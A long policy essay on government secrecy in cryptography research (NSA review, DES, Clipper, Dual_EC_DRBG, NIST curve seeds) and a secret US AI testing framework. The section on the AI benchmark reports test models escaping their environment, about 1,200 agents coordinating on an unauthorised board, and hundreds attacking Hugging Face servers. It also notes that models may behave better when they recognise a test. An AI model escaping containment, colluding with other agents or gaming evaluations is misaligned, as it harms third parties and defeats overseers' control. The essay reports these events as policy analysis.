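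The system has since grown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of Patent Office figures, shows 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024. Agencies requested 356 new orders in the year to that date, up from 125 the year before, but the NSA requested only two of them. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law, gives the latest count as 6,543 and says that 18 orders in the 2025 fiscal year were against private inventors. Outsiders cannot tell from the total how many orders are justified, because the inventions are secret and the agencies have not published their current criteria.

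### Inman's case for review

Inman became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He was puzzled that academics cared about encryption, since he thought its only buyers outside government were drug dealers, so he went to California to ask why. Researchers there told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government wouldn't do it for them.

He came to accept that public research could be useful, but still thought it dangerous without some limits. In a January 1979 speech, he gave two reasons. Academics might rediscover methods that the NSA used to break foreign codes, and foreign governments that read about the methods would improve their codes. Academics might also expose the principles behind America's own code machines.

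Such machines stayed in service for a long time. Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), an appendix to a National Academies report, noted that some equipment then in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing codes to last through 2030. One published result could force the government to replace equipment years early.

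The law gave Inman few ways to prevent this. Secrecy orders applied only to people who sought patents, and export rules applied mainly to equipment and closely related technical data. Nothing stopped an American from publishing a theorem in an American journal. Inman was interested in powers like those over nuclear information, but with more protection for researchers. He said any restriction should cover only a "central core" of information. The government would have to convince a court that the restriction was needed, perhaps a court that could hear secret evidence. It would also have to compensate anyone who lost money.

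This proposal was much more careful than the rule that made nuclear information secret from the moment it was created. But Inman couldn't publicly support his claims about the danger, because the evidence was secret. He suggested that the House Intelligence Committee examine cases where publication had damaged intelligence work and report its conclusions without the details.

Inman also told Congress in 1980 that the government had already examined every idea academics had published. His staff worried about what those academics might discover in the next ten years. This made their concern more credible, but it also suggested that secrecy could not keep these ideas from outsiders for long.

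An NSA panel had given Inman three choices: do nothing, seek new legislation or ask for voluntary cooperation. He first tried legislation. According to the NSA history, his bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might limit academic freedom.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman then turned to the universities. The American Council on Education, which represents colleges, set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of basic research, paid for it. The group's members included Davida, several mathematicians and computer scientists, and the NSA's chief lawyer, Daniel Schwartz.

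None of the members sought security clearances for the work. Schwartz asked them to accept, at least provisionally, that publishing research might endanger national security, and said they would have to take this on faith. In May they voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without yet deciding whether it was desirable. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few members knew anything about cryptology.

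The group considered making review compulsory but decided against it, partly because members felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Their report, which Denning (1981), in *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, brought to computer scientists through a leading journal, proposed a trial:

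- The NSA would describe the subjects that concerned it, after consulting scientific societies, and invite authors to send in their papers.
- Authors would send papers to the NSA and to journals at the same time, so a review would not have to delay publication.
- The NSA would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as secrecy allowed.
- An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

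Authors and journals could ignore the whole process, including the committee's advice.

Davida was the only member to reject the plan. In a minority report he argued against any restraint, partly because nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge with direct practical uses. He had told Congress that cheap microprocessors let people turn an abstract procedure into a working encryption machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for more control.

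### Two papers out of 46

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found national security problems in only two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how the problems were resolved. He does not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA was right about either paper.

The NSA still disliked the arrangement. It worried that it would set a precedent and that an author might publish before its reviewers had finished. It most feared a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might be published despite the arrangement and do serious damage. The NSA expected such a paper to become more likely as the field grew.

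The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as people found more and more uses for cryptography. By 1989, it gave the NSA little control. That year, Xerox sent the agency a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman had spoken for in 1977. The NSA objected, and Xerox agreed not to publish it, but someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

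The NSA probably held back more because its position was weak than out of goodwill. It had failed to get a law passed, and the secrecy orders had brought it terrible publicity. If it had asked for too many changes, authors could have stopped sending it papers. Hellman pointed out that researchers could also give a hundred talks about a result before submitting it to a journal.

The field also suited light review. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA had experts who could understand the work, and few of the papers caused problems. But the figure of two in 46 may understate how often the NSA would have objected under compulsory review, because authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit their papers.

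### Pressure through grants

The NSA had more influence through research funding. From 1977 the NSF sent it proposals for cryptography research, but the NSF would not accept an objection without reasons. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal. Inman called him the next day and offered NSA money instead. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency would classify his results, and he called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies".

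The NSF approved his grant that December on the condition that he report any results that might need to be secret and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them. When the NSF wanted similar terms for Rivest, MIT objected and negotiated different wording. MIT was already sending its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, so the dispute was more about whether the NSA could delay publication than whether it saw the research.

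Controlling grants worked only if officials could recognise important research in advance. According to Stanford Magazine, the NSA had earlier approved the NSF grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. In its history, the agency complains that his proposal was so general that reviewers "did not spot the threat".

### Export controls and the *Bernstein* case

By the 1990s companies were building encryption into ordinary software, and the government controlled it mainly by restricting exports. Americans could use strong encryption at home, but companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Officials readily approved only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. A bit is a single 0 or 1, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the 40-bit key protecting a message from Netscape's web browser in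 eight days, using other people's computers when they were idle.

Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) reported that the NSA and the FBI publicly defended the limits, while Microsoft and other companies wanted to sell their best products abroad. The policy made some sense for an intelligence agency because most people use whatever security comes with their software. Weak defaults kept many foreign messages readable, even though a determined government could write something more secure. But they also exposed foreign customers, including those who dealt with American companies, to criminals.

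The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report by a National Research Council panel, called for looser export controls. It also described how officials had applied the rules to talks at scientific meetings inside the United States, on the theory that telling a foreigner something could count as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech. The government replied that it was regulating what a program did, not the ideas in it. This distinction could be awkward to apply. The government had already let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook with printed encryption code but not a disk containing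 the same code.

A federal judge sided with Bernstein, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another. It objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will, without firm deadlines or court review. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making computers work.

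Later that year, the appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. In January 2000, before they heard it, the government loosened its export rules. Companies could now export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single technical review, and programmers could post publicly available source code online if they notified officials. The courts eventually dismissed Bernstein's case because the government was no longer threatening to enforce the rules against him. As with *The Progressive*, officials retreated before a higher court could make a lasting decision about their power to restrict publication.

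Commercial pressure and foreign competition probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuit. The NSA had also changed its position and supported looser controls by the end of the 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

Weak export encryption was still a problem fifteen years after the government gave up the policy behind it. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted it and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using it, which left Americans as exposed as anyone else.

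### Did open research harm national security?

Inman later told Stanford Magazine that less foreign traffic had become unreadable than he and the NSA had expected, because people outside government had shown little demand for encryption. His admission is valuable because he had seen the secret evidence and had every reason to defend his old warnings. But he left the NSA in 1981, long before encryption became standard on phones and websites. Intelligence agencies have surely lost access to some messages since then, and the public cannot know how important those messages were.

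The benefits are easier to see. In *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a 1981 study for the Commerce Department, Walling, Parker and Wood argued that bank transfers, trade secrets and private records needed strong protection. By 2014, RSA protected most encrypted internet traffic, and Inman had come to share Hellman's worry. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet and said that if he could decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies as well as the government.

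For comparison, Ellis had the idea of public-key cryptography at GCHQ around 1970, but GCHQ didn't reveal this until 1997. No bank or business could use the idea until Diffie and Hellman published it about six years after Ellis had it. That delay may have helped Western intelligence agencies, but the idea was not going to stay secret for decades.

On this evidence, open research helped national security more than it hurt it. If NSA reviewers had understood Rivest's grant proposal, they would probably have tried to stop the work that later protected much of the American economy. They were among the best cryptographers in the world, but their job was to read foreign messages, and they did not foresee how much ordinary people would come to depend on computers.

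Researchers can misjudge the risks too. Hellman told Stanford Magazine that during the dispute he had followed his ego instead of asking what was right. He later decided he would still have done most of the same things, but said the work "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

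## What is lost when outsiders cannot check?

Under the prepublication review scheme, academics could not read the NSA's assessments of their cryptography papers. Reviewers in a closed review like this may be excellent, but they don't publish their evidence or reasoning, so outsiders can rarely tell how good the reviews are. Cryptography is an exception, because several products of closed review ended up in phones, banks and websites, where outsiders could eventually analyze them.

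### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, asked for a cipher that businesses and civilian agencies could share. IBM submitted one, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. The final version, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became a federal standard in 1977, and banks relied on it for decades.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) scrambles data partly with eight lookup tables, known as S-boxes. Anyone could read the tables, but IBM and the NSA would not explain how the designers had chosen the entries. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

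The tables, called S-boxes, turned out to be unusually strong. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that turn up too often give clues to the key. The attack defeated several other ciphers but was barely useful against DES. When Biham and Shamir replaced the S-boxes with random ones, DES became much easier to break.

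Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. His team knew about the attack by 1974 and designed the tables to resist it. IBM kept quiet after talks with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency also helped strengthen the tables.

According to the same history, the NSA wanted shorter keys. It asked for 48 bits, IBM preferred 64, and they settled on 56. Diffie and Hellman objected at once, and in 1977 they estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. They needed no secrets to make this argument, since it depended only on the number of possible keys and the price of chips. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine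 tested about 90 billion keys a second, so the choice of key length made an enormous difference:

| Key length | Time to try every key at that speed |
|---|---|
| 48 bits (the NSA's request) | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits (the standard) | 9 days |
| 64 bits (IBM's preference) | 6.5 years |

The NSA had therefore helped protect DES against a sophisticated attack while weakening it against the simplest one. This made sense for an agency that could afford a huge search and thought most of its rivals could not, but less sense for banks, which needed a cipher that would last.

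The tables gave much less protection against another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published in 1993. Outsiders still don't know whether the NSA missed this attack or knew about it and said nothing. NIST chose the replacement for DES in an open international contest, which two Belgians won.

### How long did secret discoveries stay ahead?

GCHQ's lead over public research was much shorter in public-key encryption. Ellis had shown by 1970 that such encryption was possible, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found one in 1973 that was essentially RSA. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman later published.

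Public researchers caught up with Williamson in two years and with Cocks in about four, but they took at least 16 years to find differential cryptanalysis. One likely reason is that Diffie and Hellman were already looking for a way to share keys without couriers, whereas few people outside government knew how to design a strong cipher or had a reason to look for the attack. An agency with a secret result cannot easily tell whether outsiders are close to finding it. In 1975 nobody at GCHQ could have known that Williamson's lead would end the following year.

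GCHQ also seems to have made little use of its lead. Its experts doubted that the methods were practical on the computers of the time. They apparently overlooked digital signatures, which Diffie and Hellman described in 1976. Signatures let a computer check who sent a file or software update. GCHQ's mathematicians were clearly capable of inventing them, but their organisation dealt mainly with government messages. Ellis died a few weeks before GCHQ made the work public in December 1997.

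### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the police listen with a warrant. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The police could use the serial number to get both halves of the chip's key, then recover the call's key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything unless the checksum was correct.

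The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was secret. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts study it, including Dorothy Denning, who had earlier publicised the report of the Public Cryptography Study Group. In July 1993 they reported no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack with a shortcut, and said that trying every key would stay impractical for 30 to 40 years. They promised a later report on the rest of the system.

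Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the rest of the system in 1994. The receiving chip tested each block with a 16-bit checksum, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 tries. Using a prototype card from the NSA, Blaze could find a block that passed in about 42 minutes on average. Someone who sent a fake block would still get the full protection of Skipjack, but the police would get nothing they could use. The wait was awkward for phone calls but hardly mattered for email.

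The panel seems to have been right about Skipjack. After the government declassified it in 1998, cryptographers found a theoretical attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. Blaze needed a device to experiment on and the freedom to publish his results, but not access to the cipher. Clipper failed in the market anyway, largely because customers did not want the government to hold their keys, and no review of the cipher could have changed that.

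### The suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so software makes them with a random number generator. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

It uses an elliptic curve, an equation whose solutions, called points, can be added together in a special way. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. Computers can do this quickly, but working backwards from the result to the number is impractical on a large curve.

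Dual_EC_DRBG has two fixed points, P and Q, and a secret number, s. At each step it outputs most of s × Q and makes its next secret number from s × P. Suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to e × Q and kept the number e. That person could multiply the output by e:

e × (s × Q) = s × (e × Q) = s × P

The eavesdropper could then use one output to work out the next secret number, and from that every later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the eavesdropper would have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

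The NSA had supplied P and Q without showing how it chose them. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft noted that the points could hide a backdoor, a secret way in, although they could not show that anyone had e. NIST left the generator in its standard.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST then advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and withdrew it from its recommendations in April 2014. The NSA has never confirmed that the generator had a backdoor, but its research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop support for it was "regrettable".

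The weakness probably helped people outside the NSA as well. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different Q. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced that Q in 2012, apparently to read the traffic.

Public scrutiny identified the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG about 14 months after publication. Removing it took more than six years after that, because Shumow and Ferguson could not make the NSA explain where the points came from.

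### The curve seeds

The NSA also supplied NIST with numbers, called seeds, used to create a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 and that now protect much of the web. The seeds were meant to make the curves trustworthy. The designers scrambled each seed with a standard formula, called a hash function, and built a curve from the result. This stopped them from starting with a weak curve and working backwards to a seed. But if they secretly knew that a certain kind of curve was weak, they could have tried seed after seed until one produced such a curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) estimated how much computation such sabotage would take for an imaginary standards authority.

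The name was presumably a nod to Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician behind the real curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a story that he made the seeds from a joke phrase such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". According to an account reproduced in Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023), Solinas later tried to recreate the seeds to show that they were harmless, but had forgotten the phrase. He died in 2023, and later that year Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered $12,288 for the phrase, or triple if the winner gave the money to charity.

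Anthropic claimed the prize in October 2026, after a Claude model had solved the puzzle in less than half an hour. The seeds came from a program rather than a joke phrase. The program fed the time from a computer's clock into an ordinary random number generator, then tried one seed after another until it found a usable curve. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) described how he rewrote the program and reproduced the seeds. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd the program tried after starting from the clock time on 16 August 1997.

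This makes a backdoor very unlikely. The most worrying proposal, from Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, required a designer to choose among about 2^70 seeds, or more than a billion trillion. Valsorda assumed that the NSA could have started from any second in 1997 or 1998 and picked any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so the agency would have had about a billion choices, less than a trillionth of the number the proposal required.

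The program accepts about twice as many seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others are missing. Valsorda suspects a bug or an undocumented check, and he allowed for 16 seeds per starting time to cover such possibilities.

Most specialists already trusted the curves. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have found a weakness that everyone else then missed for more than 15 years. But Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged public confidence in sound systems. Robinson (2026), writing in *A Good Day for Cryptography* for the non-profit group that received the prize, also said such doubt "chips away at trust". Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, traces part of the suspicion to Dual_EC_DRBG, which he treats as a proven backdoor. The NSA had behaved honestly over the curves but could not prove it, because nobody had kept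 a record of how the program worked.

### Where closed review did well and badly

Closed reviewers did best on narrow technical questions about a cipher's strength, and were right about the DES tables and Skipjack. They did worse when their agency stood to gain from a weaker product, as with the DES key length and probably Dual_EC_DRBG, and when the problem lay outside the part they were reviewing, as with Clipper.

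These cases may make closed review look worse than it is, because scandals get a lot of publicity and mistakes that an agency quietly fixes get none. Open review also misses flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK, a signature method that cryptographers had already been examining in public. But HAWK was still a candidate for standardization, so the attack affected no system in use, whereas an attack on DES's 56-bit keys affected banks all over the world.

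### What can outsiders learn about the AI benchmark?

The American benchmarking of covered frontier models is also closed. Outsiders can test a model after its public release, but they cannot see what officials asked it, how it scored or what score would have led to restrictions. If officials set a poor test, outsiders are unlikely to find out before something goes wrong.

An incident in July 2026 shows why the details of a test matter to researchers. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing from a non-profit that opposes authoritarian government, investigators found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

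A test that measures how well one model can hack might miss a danger from hundreds of copies working together. The American benchmark may cover this danger, but a researcher working on the problem has no way to find out. De Mooy (2026) warns in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that reviewing models one at a time overlooks the systems people build from them. The Clipper panel's published findings had a similar gap, since they covered the cipher but not the system around it.

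Customers mainly need to know about the test's consequences. A bank that builds its fraud checks on a model would want to know whether the government might suddenly restrict the model, how long the restriction could last and whether a rival bank already has the next version. Arthur Rothrock, whose legal-software company had sued over the Fable order in June, supported Protect Democracy's case in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026).

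Legislators can receive classified information that customers cannot, so Congress could check the benchmark even if it stays secret. But according to Protect Democracy, Congress had not seen even the unclassified rules by September. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. State legislators have less access. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) pointed out that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal rules.

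### The lawsuit over the framework

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which can refuse under nine exemptions. On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four government bodies for the text of the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participants. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, which the White House had launched in July as a government clearinghouse for software flaws. The group said it did not want the classified benchmark or threshold. It sued on 1 September, after none of the four had released a record or agreed to speed up its response.

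Later that month the White House science office released 132 pages. Almost everything in them was blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, and little was visible beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four defendants. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld every page. With its letter came a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

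| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified national security information, and Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers certain internal advice, legal advice and communications with the president.

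A White House official told Axios in August that the framework was unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with the claim under Exemption 1. The official may have been mistaken or meant only part of the framework. The government may also have classified the document later, though stricter rules apply if it does so after someone has requested the record.

The claim under Exemption 3 relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. That law does not obviously cover rules the government wrote itself. Exemption 5 usually protects advice that officials receive before they make a decision, but the White House had announced that the framework was final. The exemption might still apply if the document counts as a communication with the president. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American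 Innovation, who filed his own request, told The Daily Signal for *SCOOP* (2026) that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege".

The government has a better case for keeping the 28 messages secret. It says the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had sent to the cyber director's office. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would also help a thief looking for the least secure organisation.

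Even without the names, the index shows that the messages went to AI companies and identified partners who were, in Bot Mutiny's description, "cleared" for access before release. This supports reports that officials approved the partners for GPT-5.6, and makes it less likely that OpenAI merely told the government about them, as its account suggested. The messages began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were apparently approving partners before they had finished the rules.

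The only record the government listed on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE was the draft executive order from May. The government may have a fuller legal analysis that fell outside the search. If it does not, officials were influencing the release of major products with very little written legal justification.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, but they do not accept every claim. The Department of Justice's case summary, *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), describes a ruling that the office overseeing American intelligence agencies had offered "little more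 than boilerplate language" to justify withholding two paragraphs under Exemptions 1 and 3.

### What the testers publish

Government testing can be more open than this. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Britain's institute still publishes detailed results, including its evaluation of Mythos Preview.

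The work of the American institute, now called CAISI, has become harder for outsiders to follow. Days after the June executive order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. If so, the instruction had exceptions, because CAISI later published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. That report was useful, but the public could most easily do without reports of this kind, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it. Outsiders can test a closed American model before its release only if the developer lets them.

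Companies and independent evaluators were much more open about the Hugging Face attack. About six weeks after the attack, on 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had happened and why its safeguards had failed. The same day, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Other developers could use both reports to look for the same problem in their own systems.

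OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, but a company can decline to invite anyone, so their work is a weaker check than an inspection that a developer cannot refuse. It still provided a kind of outside check that the government's review lacks, because other people could read and dispute the findings.

The framework could make independent testing harder. If the government takes its 30 days first, evaluators such as METR would have to wait, then either become trusted partners or test the model after release. Developers in a hurry to launch are unlikely to wait another month for them. De Mooy counted roughly 100 approved organisations in August but found no published criteria for joining them, and she doubts that researchers and small firms will have the standing to negotiate a place.

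### The case for secret tests

The best reply to these complaints is that publishing a test can ruin it, because developers can train models on the questions. They may do so by accident, since the questions end up on websites that developers copy for training data. This may help explain why, in the LessWrong analysis, open models lagged further behind closed models on private tests than on public ones.

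Cyber tests are also risky to publish. To find out whether a model can shut down a water company, testers have to build a realistic copy of the company's network, including a realistic way to break in. Publishing the exercise would teach attackers how to break into a real one. Even the results could help them, since criminals who knew that one model was especially good at a certain attack would know which model to steal or jailbreak. A model that had read about a test during training might also recognise it later and behave better than usual.

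These are good reasons to keep the questions and some of the results secret. Even some critics of the administration accept this. Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

De Mooy thinks officials could also publish a rough threshold for review, as they did for encryption exports, where companies knew the permitted key length but the government's methods stayed secret. Developers might aim just below a public limit, since companies under the export rules built products with exactly the key length that officials would approve. But developers cannot plan for a review if they cannot predict whether their model will need one.

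The NSA had a comparable reason for its silence about DES, since explaining the S-boxes would have revealed differential cryptanalysis to foreign governments. But admitting that it had asked for shorter keys would have revealed only that it wanted a weaker standard. The executive order likewise separates the AI benchmark from the framework by putting it in its own classified process, so the framework's seven withheld pages are unlikely to contain many test questions.

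## Will a government use early access to defend or to attack?

The framework's unpublished terms on how agencies may use a model matter most for the NSA, because its two jobs conflict. It needs software makers to fix flaws to protect American systems, but it also needs some flaws to remain unfixed so it can spy on foreign governments. Many of its targets use the same phones, routers and versions of Windows as Americans.

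The NSA is also very good at testing a model's hacking ability. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and cope with a sudden encryption crisis. That is a little unfair to CAISI, but the NSA's skill at testing comes largely from breaking into well-defended foreign networks, and few people elsewhere have comparable experience.

### How officials decide which flaws to keep

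A US agency that finds a zero-day vulnerability normally has to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials then decide whether to tell the software's maker about the flaw or keep it secret for spying, police work or attack. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017.

The agency sends the flaw to an NSA-run secretariat, which notifies the other members. They have five business days to say whether they have a stake in the decision. If they disagree about what to do, a review board considers the flaw. The CIA and the Defense Department sit on the board, but so do the Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security departments. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. Every year, it reconsiders each flaw it keeps secret.

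The charter lists four kinds of consideration:

- Defence: how many people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and use the flaw, how much harm would follow, and whether users would install a fix.
- Intelligence, policing and military operations: how useful the flaw is against important targets, and whether the government has another way to reach them.
- Commerce: how much the government's relations with industry would suffer if companies learned that it had known about the flaw.
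- Foreign relations: how other countries would react to the same news.

The charter favours disclosing a flaw "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it, but gives no method for weighing a hospital's safety against a good source of intelligence. It also lets agreements with companies or foreign governments restrict disclosure. An agency that finds flaws with a model it received under a nondisclosure agreement may therefore be able to avoid telling the product's maker, depending on the agreement's terms, which nobody has published.

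Officials have released few figures on how many flaws they disclose. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The percentage did not show how serious the other flaws were, or how long the agency had used a flaw before disclosing it. The government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had first considered in earlier years and had presumably kept for a time. It did not report how many flaws it was still keeping.

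The security researcher Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The charter does mention NSA-approved cryptographic functions, but it makes the NSA responsible for submitting flaws in them. Soghoian also recalls a dispute over Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. In 2014 Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this, and the public has never seen records that would settle the matter.

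AI could also overwhelm the process. If the NSA used a model like Mythos to confirm just 1,000 flaws in a year, it would have more than 25 times as many as the government disclosed in 2023. A board of senior officials could not debate each one, so most would be disclosed or kept secret according to the agency's default.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. They had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, but the exploit was producing very good intelligence.

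Someone then stole EternalBlue from the NSA. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools in August 2016. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world, showing criminals and governments what the exploit could do.

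WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone opening an attachment. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the health service estimated that it had to cancel more than 19,000 appointments. The British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. A security researcher stopped the first version by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

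The NSA shared the fault with the many victims who had not installed Microsoft's patch, which had been available for 59 days. But if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it, they would have had years to install a patch. Even at the lower of the rediscovery rates estimated before AI, someone else had about a one-in-four chance of finding the flaw within five years.

It is harder to judge whether the NSA should have kept the flaw secret at all, because the public does not know what intelligence the agency gained from it. That intelligence may have helped prevent an attack worse than WannaCry. The officials who decided could estimate this benefit, but the hospitals that bore part of the risk had no say in the decision.

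Even if an agency is right that nobody else is likely to find a flaw, someone could steal the exploit it has built. If an AI model helps the agency build hundreds of exploits, a single theft could expose them all.

### What the NSA does with Mythos

Axios reported that in April 2026 the NSA had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect banks and power plants, did not. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

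This does not show that officials had chosen attack over defence. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The national cyber director was also negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. Still, security teams at infrastructure companies often look to CISA for advice on which threats to deal with first, and its staff could not try the model that worried those companies most.

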